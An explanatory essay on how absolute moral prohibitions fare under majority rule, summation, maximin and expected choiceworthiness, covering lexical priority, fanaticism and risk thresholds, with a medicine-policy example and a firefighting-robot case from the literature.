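# Absolute moral commitments in collective decisions under majority rule and other aggregation rules

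## Absolute moral demands and the ways groups combine them

Some people hold moral commitments that no amount of any other good can outweigh. A pacifist may refuse to kill one person even to save a thousand. International law likewise forbids states to torture, even in an emergency. A person or moral theory with such a commitment is *absolutist*.

Absolutists often belong to groups that have to make one decision for everybody, such as an electorate, a hospital board or a family. These groups need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's rankings or values into one choice. Majority voting is the most familiar. Other rules add up numerical values, pick the middle value, give each person a budget of votes, or leave people to bargain. A handful of absolutists can settle the outcome under some of these rules, while under others their commitment changes nothing until they are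 more than half the group. Most of the tools for working out how much influence absolutists have under each rule come from social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, which goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France.

### Lexical priority

The usual way to write down an absolute demand is to give one value *lexical priority* over another, so that any difference in the first outweighs every difference in the second. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects the order only if the first letters are the same. Formally, each option gets a pair of numbers (c₁, c₂). Option (a₁, a₂) is better than option (b₁, b₂) if a₁ is greater than b₁, or if a₁ equals b₁ and a₂ is greater than b₂. So (0, 7) is better than (−1, 10), and also better than (−1, 10,000,000). Values are *Archimedean* when enough of a lesser good always outweighs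 a greater one, so values ranked by lexical priority are not Archimedean.

The idea of giving one value absolute priority over another is older than the notation for it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, found it in Hutcheson's and Mill's accounts of higher pleasures and in Kant's priority of right, and used it himself to rank equal liberty above the principle for economic and social inequalities. He conceded that such an order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment". He also saw that it works only if people can fully satisfy the first demand. A prohibition usually meets this condition, because several of the available options will involve no violation, and people can then use the second value to choose among them. A first principle of maximising total happiness does not meet it, because there is always more happiness to produce and so the second principle never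 applies.

Another complaint, made by Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, is that lexical rankings unreasonably let a tiny amount of the first value outweigh any amount of the second. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed letting the first value decide only when the difference exceeds some threshold, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the options are (0, 2), (0.6, 1) and (1.2, 0). The first option beats the second because they differ by only 0.6 on the first value, so the second value decides. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first, because their difference of 1.2 on the first value exceeds the threshold. Goswami and colleagues see no problem with strict lexical rankings where the options never differ by tiny amounts. A whole violation of a prohibition is not a tiny difference,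 but a difference in the risk of a violation can be, and this creates more trouble for absolutists.

### Absolute, unbounded and very large demands

Two other kinds of demand are easily confused with an absolute one. An *unbounded demand* is measured in ordinary numbers and has no upper limit. Someone who counts each animal killed as a loss of one unit makes an unbounded demand, since enough deaths would outweigh any fixed human benefit. But this person would accept one animal's death for a benefit worth two units, and an absolutist about killing animals would not. A *very large finite demand* is also measured in ordinary numbers, but its size is fixed. For example, someone who considers one lie as bad as 10,000 deaths would lie to save 10,001 people.

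All three may lead to the same behaviour in everyday choices, because the stakes on the other side never get high enough to reveal a difference. Under some aggregation rules, they quickly lead to different behaviour.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. On the absolutist view, lying is always wrong, though saving lives is still good and saving more is better. One way to represent this view is to give the lie a value of minus infinity. This loses information, because a lie that saves ten people and a lie that saves nobody get the same value, though the absolutist prefers the first. Another way keeps only the ranking of the options and attaches no meaning to how much worse lying is. A lexical pair, in which the first number takes priority, keeps more information. Lying gets (−1,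 10) and staying silent gets (0, 0), so the pair records the ten lives saved even though they can't change the verdict.

Even careful work can confuse an absolute demand with a very large finite one. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room is a collapsed person who will die without help. The left-hand room has four registered residents, with a 50% chance that they are still inside. The paper describes the robot as having an absolute obligation, under the example's deontological theory, to the person in plain danger. But it assigns that theory finite values of −10,000 for choosing the left room and −1,000 for choosing the right, compared with −1 and −2 respectively under a utilitarian theory. Szabo and colleagues explain that they took the idea from threshold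 deontology, which treats obligations as very strong but not absolute. The demand they model is therefore finite, and some number of lives would outweigh it.

### Why one number is not always enough

Many aggregation rules take a single number from each person for each option, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that it can be impossible to turn lexical pairs into single numbers that preserve their ranking. Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof. Suppose such numbers exist. At any level *a* of the first value, the option (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so its number is higher, and there is a gap between the two numbers. At any higher level *b*, even the worse option, (b, 1), must get a higher number than (a, 2), so the gap for *b* lies wholly above the gap for *a*. Every level of the first value therefore needs its own separate gap on the number line,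 and every gap contains at least one fraction. But all the fractions can be put in a numbered list, and the points on a continuous scale can't, so a continuous first value has too many levels for each to have its own gap.

The proof depends on the first value varying continuously. If it moves in whole steps, as a count of violations does, a single number can represent both values. This number is the sum of the first entry and the second entry, with the second compressed to lie between 0 and 1. Every option without a violation then scores above 0, and every option with one scores below 0. But each further life saved has to add less than the one before to keep the second entry below 1, and an absolutist may well think that the hundredth life matters as much as the first. The combined score therefore preserves the order of the options but distorts the distances between them, which doesn't affect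 a vote but can change the result under a rule that adds numbers up.

### Majority rule

Under *majority rule*, the winner between two options is the one that more people prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* expresses this as a sum in which each vote for the first option counts as +1 and each vote for the second as −1. The first option wins if the total is positive, the second wins if it is negative, and the two tie if it is zero.

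The best-known argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that it is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain). It must not matter who cast which vote (anonymity). If everyone switches sides, the result must switch too (neutrality). If some voters move towards an option that was winning or tied, that option must win (positive responsiveness).

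A group of 100 voters illustrates why only majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Neutrality requires a 50–50 split to be a tie, since swapping the sides leaves the count unchanged. Positive responsiveness means that if one voter then switches sides, the side that gains the vote wins, and gaining more votes can't undo that win. So a side with at least 51 votes always wins, which is majority rule.

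Each departure from majority rule violates one of the conditions. Weighted votes break anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the status quo breaks neutrality. It would protect absolutists who like the status quo but not those who don't.

With three or more options, the group can vote on them two at a time. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that no other option beats in these votes. A group may have no Condorcet winner. For example, if a third of the group ranks x over y over z, another third ranks y over z over x, and the rest rank z over x over y, each option loses to another by two to one.

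### The intense minority

May's conditions take into account only which option each voter prefers, not how strongly. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), using the case of a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority almost as large that very strongly prefers the other. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote him as saying of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Dahl nonetheless doubted that any constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem.

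Kendall and Carey start with a smaller case, in which two couples have finished dinner and are deciding how to spend the evening. Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat, while the other three don't much care. Some theorists would find it obvious that he should get his way, even if the other three all prefer the same alternative. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that strong preferences should prevail just because they are strong. They also doubt that opinion polls measure intensity in a way that a political system could use.

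Absolutists make Dahl's problem of intensity much harder. Mr. Smith is tired, but one can imagine him giving way for a sufficiently good film. An absolutist would not give way for any benefit. A rule that ignores intensity treats a grave prohibition like a mild taste, while one that counts it has to assign a weight to a demand whose holder rejects any such weight.

How strongly people care can slightly affect a majority vote, because it affects who turns out. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes simple majority rule, where the option with more votes wins, from absolute majority rule, where an option needs the votes of more than half of all voters. If 97 people mildly favour an option and 95 of them stay at home, three determined opponents win a simple majority vote by three to two. Under absolute majority rule, their three votes would not be enough.

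### People with votes and theories with degrees of belief

The same mathematics applies to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In MacAskill and colleagues' account, moral theories replace individuals, and the *choiceworthiness* of an act according to a theory (how strong the reasons for it are) replaces an individual's utility. The person's degree of belief in a theory, her *credence*, becomes its voting weight. Szabo and colleagues define this formally, and they use a theory's credence to measure how far a society supports it, so the individual's problem becomes nearly the same as the group's.

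Dahl's problem also arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is fine and avoiding it would be a minor wrong, and 49% in a theory on which the act is gravely wrong. If they choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the counterpart of a majority vote, they will do the act. MacAskill and colleagues find this reckless. Where the theories' values are comparable, they prefer to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the average value of an act across moral theories, weighted by the person's credence in each.

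The analogy between outvoted people and outvoted theories is imperfect because only people can resent the result, refuse to cooperate or claim that the group has wronged them. An argument for protecting minorities that rests on fairness to persons therefore doesn't apply to theories without further argument.

### The medicine example

A small example helps compare the rules. A group of 100 people must choose one medicine policy for all its members. Option A is a cheap medicine containing an ingredient that three members consider absolutely forbidden. Option B is a more expensive substitute without the ingredient. Option C is no medicine.

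| Option | Each of the 97 others | Each of the 3 absolutists, as a pair | Each of the 3 absolutists, with a finite penalty M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap medicine with the ingredient | 10 | (−1, 10) | 10 − M |
| B: costlier substitute | 7 | (0, 7) | 7 |
| C: no medicine | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first entry in each pair records whether the group adopts a policy that uses the forbidden ingredient, and the second is the ordinary value of the medicine. The absolutists agree with everyone else about that ordinary value. The prohibition is the only reason they rank B first, C second and A last, which means they prefer no medicine to the cheap one.

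The last column replaces the prohibition with a penalty of M units. If M is below 3, the three still prefer A. If M is between 3 and 10, they prefer B to A and A to nothing. If M is above 10, their ranking matches the absolutist one. Any fixed M, however high, represents a finite demand. If M has no ceiling, the demand is unbounded. The table also describes one person with 3% credence in a theory that forbids the ingredient and 97% in a theory that does not.

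In pairwise majority votes, A beats both B and C by 97 to 3, and B beats C unanimously, so A is the Condorcet winner. The counts are the same whether M is 11 or 11 million, and also with the lexical pairs. They would still be the same if the substitute were almost as good as the cheap medicine, at 9.99 instead of 7. Majority rule has no *stakes sensitivity*, meaning that the result depends on how many people are on each side and not on how much is at stake for any of them.

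The *deciding share* of a rule is the smallest share of absolutists in a group at which the rule follows their demand. For a majority vote between A and B, it is just over half. With 50 absolutists among the 100, the vote is a tie, and with 51 the group adopts B. When a rule adds up people's values instead, a single absolutist can be enough. The result of a majority vote can also change when people vote on packages of several issues at once.

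## Why adding up values hands the decision to unbounded demands

A group can take account of how strongly people feel by having each person put a number on every option, adding up the numbers and choosing the option with the highest total. In the medicine example, 97 people give option A, the cheap medicine, 10 units each. The three absolutists each give it 10 − M, where M is their penalty for the forbidden ingredient. Option A therefore scores 970 + 3(10 − M) = 1000 − 3M. Option B, the costlier substitute, gets 7 units from all 100 people and scores 700. A wins if M is below 100, the two tie if M is exactly 100, and B wins if M is higher.

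At M = 101, each of the three absolutists gains 98 units if the group adopts B instead of A, for a total gain of 294. The other 97 people lose 3 units each, for a total loss of 291. B therefore has the higher sum, even though A would easily win a majority vote.

For a given M, the outcome depends only on the absolutists' share of the group. Everyone loses 3 units of ordinary value if the group switches from A to B, so B wins when the penalty, averaged over the whole group, exceeds 3. This happens when the absolutists' share exceeds 3/M.

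| Penalty M | Share of absolutists above which B wins |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

With a penalty M of 6, absolutists need a majority to decide the outcome under summation, just as they do under majority rule. With a penalty of a million, 181 absolutists could decide for a country of 60 million. In a group of n people, any penalty above 3n lets one member decide. A large enough group will therefore always outweigh a lone absolutist if M is fixed, but no group is large enough if M has no upper limit.

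The group can lose more than the price difference between two medicines. Without the substitute, it would have to choose between A, with a total value of 1000 − 3M, and no medicine, with a total value of 0. If M were greater than 333⅓, everybody would go without medicine.

### Adding lexical pairs

True absolutists have no M. Their values are lexical pairs, which we can add entry by entry. The other 97 people don't object to the ingredient, so their first entry is 0 for every option. A then totals (−3, 1000), B totals (0, 700) and C, no medicine, totals (0, 0). B wins because 0 beats −3, so A's 300 extra units of ordinary value don't count. A ranks below even C. One absolutist among a billion people would produce the same ranking, since −1 also loses to 0.

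When absolutists disagree with each other, the number of absolutists on each side matters again. In effect, they vote among themselves, and everyone else's interests only break ties. Suppose a fourth member of the group has an absolute objection to the substitute. B's total drops to (−1, 700), A's stays at (−3, 1000), and C wins with (0, 0), so four people's conflicting convictions leave a hundred without medicine. If a fifth member believes in an absolute duty to treat the sick, C drops to (−1, 0) and ties with B on the first entry. B then wins because its ordinary value is higher.

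### Maximin

*Maximin* picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 10 − M for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. A loses to B once M exceeds 3, which is also when the absolutists start to prefer B. One person's demand is enough to defeat A in a group of any size, and it needn't be large, let alone absolute. Lexical pairs give the same result, because A's lowest score is then (−1, 10), which is worse than any score B or C receives.

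Maximin gives this power only to people whose scores are low. Suppose the three absolutists add M to every score they give, so that A gets 10, B gets 7 + M and C gets M. Their ranking and the gaps between their scores stay the same. Under summation this makes no difference, because every option's total rises by 3M. Under maximin, the lowest scores are now 10 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, so A wins. Maximin therefore makes sense only if everyone's scores share a meaningful zero point.

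### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a famous argument for summation in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if all individuals and the social planner have expected utility preferences, the Pareto principle leads to a utilitarian evaluation.

Expected utility preferences rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and they must meet three conditions. *Completeness* means a person can compare any two gambles. *Independence* means someone who prefers x to y also prefers a 30% chance of x to a 30% chance of y, if the other 70% is the same in both cases. *Continuity* means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x with a small enough risk of z is still better than y. The Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent when every member is, and to prefer x when some member prefers x and nobody prefers the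 alternative. Together, these conditions require the group to rank options by a weighted sum of its members' values. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also sets out an impartiality condition, under which exchanging people's values among them makes no difference, so everyone has the same weight.

The argument, in outline, starts from the requirement that the group be indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's value for a gamble therefore depends only on the list of its members' values for that gamble. By independence, the group values a 50–50 gamble between two lists at the average of the values it assigns to each. A function that preserves averages in this way is linear, so the group's value is a weighted sum of its members' values, plus a constant.

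Absolutists don't satisfy continuity. They prefer B to C and C to A, so continuity would require them to prefer B with some tiny risk of A to C, having no medicine, for certain. But a one-in-a-million risk of A makes the expected first entry −0.000001, which is worse than 0, so they would choose no medicine. They would make the same choice if the risk were smaller.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, proved that the case for summation survives without continuity. They kept independence and dropped both continuity and completeness. With the Pareto conditions, and an additional one for people who cannot compare some options, the group's ranking still follows a sum, but of vectors instead of single numbers. One of their examples is a person who values fame, love and money. She finds fame and love infinitely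 more valuable than money, so money only breaks ties, and she finds fame and love only roughly comparable with each other. In general, they show that a grid of numbers can represent such values. Each row works like a lexical ranking, and one grid beats another if it does better in every row. An absolutist who can compare everything needs only one row, with the prohibition as its first entry.

The theorem doesn't settle the level at which each person's values enter the sum, just as Harsanyi's original doesn't settle the weights. This level matters a great deal in the medicine example. Suppose a unit of medicine counts equally for everybody, including absolutists. For an absolutist, the forbidden ingredient outweighs any number of those units. By the Pareto principle, the group must follow the absolutist's ranking whenever everyone else is indifferent, so the ingredient also outweighs any number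 of the absolutist's units for the group. Since everyone's units count equally, it outweighs any number of other people's units too, and one absolutist decides for the whole group.

The group could instead put the other 97 people's medicine on the same level as the prohibition, so that enough medicine outweighs a violation. But the absolutists' own medicine would then have to go on a lower level, where it only breaks ties, so their health would count for infinitely less than anybody else's. Any way of keeping the sum while stopping a lone absolutist from deciding has this effect. That is hard to defend to the three absolutists, who need medicine as much as their neighbours do.

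### One person with several moral theories

Expected choiceworthiness is the same sum with degrees of belief in place of headcounts. If someone has a 3% degree of belief in a theory that forbids the ingredient and 97% in one that doesn't, A has an expected value of 10 − 0.03M and B has 7, so the threshold is again M = 100.

This approach is appealing partly because it takes the stakes into account. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has 60% credence in a theory that values giving to her family at 60 and giving to a malaria charity at 40. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory that values giving to the charity at 1,000 and giving to her family at 10. The expected value is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family, so on this approach she should give to the charity,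 even though she thinks it more likely that she should favour her family. Few people would find this outrageous. Makins compares caution about an unlikely but grave moral wrong to wearing a seatbelt, which people do even though they don't expect to crash.

The same arithmetic looks much worse in the firefighting robot example from Szabo and colleagues, where utilitarianism favours the left-hand room by 1 unit and deontology favours the right by 9,000. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, because nearly all the people it acts for are utilitarians. The left-hand room's expected value is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000), or −100.99. The right-hand room's is 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000), or −11.98. The robot therefore goes right, despite its 99% credence in utilitarianism. Deontology determines the choice at any credence above 1 in 9,001. Maximin also sends the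 robot right, whatever the credences, because −1,000 is a better worst score than −10,000.

### Defining and proving fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues built a general definition of fanaticism from this example. They call a set of theories *dominant* if removing all the other theories would leave the overall ranking unchanged, even though those others would produce a different ranking by themselves. Deontology is dominant in the robot's case.

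One such case doesn't make a rule fanatical. Suppose the robot is evenly split between two theories that give the rooms equal and opposite scores, and then acquires a little credence in a third theory that prefers the right-hand room. The new theory decides the matter only by breaking a tie, which Szabo and colleagues consider reasonable. They object to a systematic weakness. A rule is *k-fanatical*, for some k below one half, if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that dominate the rest. The fault is worse when k is smaller. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k above zero is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

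Szabo and colleagues proved that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. Their proof gives a method for constructing a dominant theory, which the medicine example illustrates. Suppose the existing theories give A, B and C expected values of 10, 7 and 0, and a new theory held with 1% credence ranks B first, C second and A last.

1. Choose a step size larger than any difference the existing theories can make. The proof takes twice the largest absolute value, plus one, which is 21 here.
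2. Let the new theory score its options at one, two and three steps, from worst to best, and divide each score by the theory's credence. This gives A 2,100, C 4,200 and B 6,300.
3. Take the expected values. Multiplying by 1% cancels the division, so the new theory contributes 21, 42 and 63. The existing theories, now with 99% of the credence, contribute 9.9 to A, nothing to C and 6.93 to B.

The totals are 30.9 for A, 42 for C and 69.93 for B, so they rank the options as the new theory does. Even if our credence in the new theory were only one in a billion, its ranking would still prevail if its scores were ten million times as large.

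The scores in this proof are all finite, but they must grow as the credence shrinks, so no single finite theory can dominate at every level of credence. The proof therefore applies to unbounded demands, where someone can always name a higher figure. A lexical demand is more powerful because the same pair of values lets it dominate at any credence above zero.

Maximin is also Pascalian, and the proof is simpler. The new theory only has to score every option below the lowest score any existing theory gives. Its scores are then always the lowest, so its ranking becomes the overall ranking, whatever its credence. (The printed proof confuses the existing theories' worst option with their best, but swapping them fixes it.) Szabo and colleagues also show that trimmed averages limit fanaticism and that medians avoid it.

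### The case against following the stakes

Szabo and colleagues reject fanaticism because it lets one theory act as a dictator. People are unlikely to trust a machine that may ignore the moral views most of them hold. This is a good objection to fanaticism in a robot that acts for the public, but a weaker one for a private person with moral doubts, who doesn't have to give her theories equal influence.

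*Moral Uncertainty* objects that the results are absurd even for one person. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. If the ban gives lying a value of minus infinity, the expected value of lying is also minus infinity, so Doug must let ten people die because of a theory he is almost certain is false.

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised this problem in 2006, offered two replies. One is to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive it seems. The other is that Doug is wrong to give a fanatical theory more than an infinitely small credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both in *Moral Uncertainty*. If Doug gave absolutism zero credence, no evidence could change his mind, yet it is easy to imagine evidence that should, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection.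 Even an infinitely small credence seems overconfident, given that Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists. For a group, the equivalent of zero credence would be taking away the absolutists' votes.

Accepting the conclusion doesn't work either, because the rule then can't rank Doug's options. He should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong, which gives both options an expected value of minus infinity. If he also has some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, the expected values are undefined. Lexical pairs avoid this problem because −1 and −3 can be compared, unlike two infinities, but the higher level still determines everything.

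MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer two main answers of their own. The first is that ordinary uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, such as when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. Whatever solves the problem there should also solve it for moral theories. The second is that Doug should be unsure how to compare the theories. The utilitarian and the absolutist might agree about the value of saving a life, which would make lying infinitely worse for the absolutist. Or they might agree about how bad a lie is, which would mean the utilitarian puts the ten lives on the higher level, where they are worth 99 lies in the book's example. Doug should then lie if his credence in this second version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This answer is ingenious, but a group that adopted it would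 be treating some people's lives or health as infinitely more important than the absolutists' own, as in the medicine example.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that decision theory offers a solution. The most obvious candidate, a cap on how much value can be at stake, doesn't help anyone with some credence in a moral theory that has no cap. Some plausible theories have none, including the total view, on which every additional good life adds value. A cap imposed from outside would work in the medicine example, but choosing the cap amounts to choosing how many absolutists it takes to overturn A. If nobody's penalty may exceed 50, for example, it takes seven out of 100.

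Another possible remedy is risk aversion. In Baker's example, a moderate theory with 99.999% credence gives one act 10 and another 5, while a fanatical theory with the remaining 0.001% gives them 5 and a million. The expected values are about 10 and 15, so the fanatical theory wins. If the person first converts each value into a utility that cannot exceed 100, the million becomes 100, the expected utilities are about 9.97 and 5, and the moderate theory wins. But this conversion also hides differences that ought to matter. If one theory has 100,000 units at stake and the other has 10,000, both figures become 100, and the theory with the lower stakes wins if it has 51% of the credence. A person may also be unsure whether to be risk-averse at all. Under the rule without risk aversion, the fanatical act's advantage grows without limit as the million grows, so the stakes could again decide the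 outcome when the person weighs the two rules against each other.

Baker also considers the proposal to ignore possibilities that we know to be false. We may know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for our wallet is lying, but we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, and some are hard to tell apart from modest ones. In the medicine example, every M above 10 produces the same ranking, so we can't tell from arguments about right and wrong in this case whether M is 11 or 11 million. Someone who halves her credence each time M doubles, without end, has an infinite expected penalty. Baker also rejects rescaling the theories, and concludes that these difficulties make expected choiceworthiness less plausible than rival approaches to moral uncertainty that avoid fanaticism.

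Makins attributes the problem to taking the numbers from the theories. He proposes that Doug instead ask how much he himself would want to avoid lying if absolutism were true, and the answer might be a modest number. This could help a person with doubts, but it doesn't help a group that includes convinced absolutists, because their own desires already have the lexical form.

### The case for following the stakes

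Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a view about risk. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any good outcome, some tiny chance of a far greater good is better, and for any bad outcome, some tiny risk of a far greater disaster is worse. Defenders of this view argue that rejecting it has worse implications than accepting it.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) lists several of these costs. One is having to turn down attractive trade-offs. It seems reasonable to accept a 1% reduction in the chance of a good outcome if the outcome becomes ten times as good. But after a thousand such trades, the chance is down to about 1 in 23,000. To avoid that, one has to refuse a trade at some point. Another cost is that the right choice may depend on remote events that it can't affect. If total value has a ceiling, an extra good life adds less the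 more good lives have already been lived, so the value of a policy today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers fanaticism highly plausible by comparison.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences aren't circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But arguing for even a weak fanaticism requires more contentious premises, so the paper recommends a more cautious middle position, on which people may leave some gambles unranked.

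These arguments concern gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, extends them to people who doubt fanaticism. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it doesn't. She can have 50,000 units if there is a limit, or 10 billion units if there isn't, and the 10 billion seems better. A minuscule chance of infinite value if there is no limit is better still, because it is the better option on the unlimited view. By transitivity, the minuscule chance is also better than the 50,000 units, so she should act like a fanatic. To avoid this conclusion, she has to give up transitivity or prefer the 50,000 units to the 10 billion.

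The argument depends mainly on comparing 50,000 units on one theory with 10 billion on another. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that theories of value don't share a scale that would allow this comparison. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs only some pairs of outcomes where one is clearly better across the two theories, such as 10 trillion people on one view against 10,000 on the other. That reply is plausible where both theories value the same kind of thing. He says the argument doesn't extend to deontology, which values different things from consequentialism, and that he could find no similar series of trades that would make deontology dominate. His case for following the stakes therefore supports unbounded demands about the amount of good in the world much better than it supports an absolute ban on an ingredient.

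## Absolute prohibitions when every option carries some risk

People rarely know whether an act will break a prohibition. A factory may let a trace of the forbidden ingredient into the substitute medicine, and a careful court may still punish someone innocent. Absolutists therefore have to decide how much weight to give the risk of a violation. The most natural mathematical answer is much stricter than most of them intend.

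That answer is to take the expected value of each entry in the lexical pair, then compare those values in order. Suppose the group wants to buy the substitute, which comes in two versions. The weak version has a 0.0010 probability of containing the ingredient and is worth 0.007 units to each person. The full-strength version has a 0.0011 probability and is worth 7 units, a thousand times as much. An absolutist's expected pairs are (−0.0010, 0.007) and (−0.0011, 7), so she prefers the weak version. She gives up almost all the benefit to avoid one extra violation in every 10,000 decisions. With three absolutists among 100 people, the group's totals are (−0.0030, 0.7) and (−0.0033, 700), so the group also buys the weak version. If going without medicine carried no risk, the group would buy neither.

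When outcomes are certain, the second value still matters because options without a violation tie on the first entry, but probabilities of violation hardly ever tie. Anyone who calculates them finely enough will find a difference between two options, perhaps in the tenth decimal place, and that difference settles the choice. Someone who rounded to the nearest percent would treat the same two options as equally safe and choose the one that does better on the second value. So the more precisely people calculate, the less the lower values matter. In effect, a prohibition that people could fully obey becomes a goal of making violations as unlikely as possible, and there is nearly always some way to make them a little less likely.

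### Permitting everything or forbidding everything

In *Moral Priorities Under Risk* (2018), the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach distinguishes two problems for absolutists who try to handle risk. Their view may permit every option, or it may forbid every option because each carries a tiny risk. Attempts to avoid both problems can produce a view that permits acts individually but forbids them together.

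If a violation has a value of minus infinity and every option risks one, every option becomes permissible. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million risk of a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected value, and so does giving no drug. Lexical pairs avoid this, because −0.00000001 is better than −0.2.

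Absolute prohibitions face a problem with tiny risks. Suppose a friend has a headache and a short drive to the pharmacy has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If lives have lexical priority over headaches, the drive is wrong, however many headaches it would cure. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything we do might break a promise we have forgotten. An absolute duty to keep promises would therefore rule out almost every act if it forbade any risk of breaking one. An absolute ban on punishing the innocent would similarly rule out all criminal punishment.

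If absolutists instead applied the prohibition only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. In the medicine example, the three absolutists would lose their special influence as soon as someone found a small chance that the cheap medicine didn't contain the ingredient.

### A probability threshold

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) argues against the compromise of forbidding an act only when the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The absolutist theory being tested allows killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose.

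The threshold causes a problem when two skiers each threaten a different group of ten. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is allowed. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.64%, so shooting both is forbidden. Absolutists might reply that each shot should be judged separately. Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with a single bullet. It would be odd if he were allowed to shoot them both with two bullets but not with one.

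Huemer argues that such cases violate the plausible principle that if one act is right whether or not you do another, and the other is right whether or not you do the first, then doing both is right. A bomb disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires, but set it off by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample, because cutting one wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. The two shootings don't interfere with each other in this way.

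The threshold also seems arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* questions why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) derives a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking the promise, painting when there was no promise (5 units), watching the game when there was no promise (20 units) and keeping the promise.

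If the probability of a promise is 50%, painting dominates the game. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5 units, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. They are equally likely to be worth at least 20, and only painting can reach the best outcome. If the probability is 49%, neither dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 49% chance. The argument does not depend on how much worse a broken promise is than a missed game, so an absolutist can accept it.

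But 50% is a very lax standard for a serious prohibition. A judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents the result as a minimum requirement, to which absolutists can add stricter ones, but they would have to defend those in some other way.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) applies the threshold to each potential victim instead. Neither skier faces more than a 6% risk of being wronged, so shooting both is allowed. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% threshold per person, he may use the computer, because no individual faces more than a 10% risk from it, but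 he may not shoot the brother. I think this is a decisive objection to using the threshold by itself.

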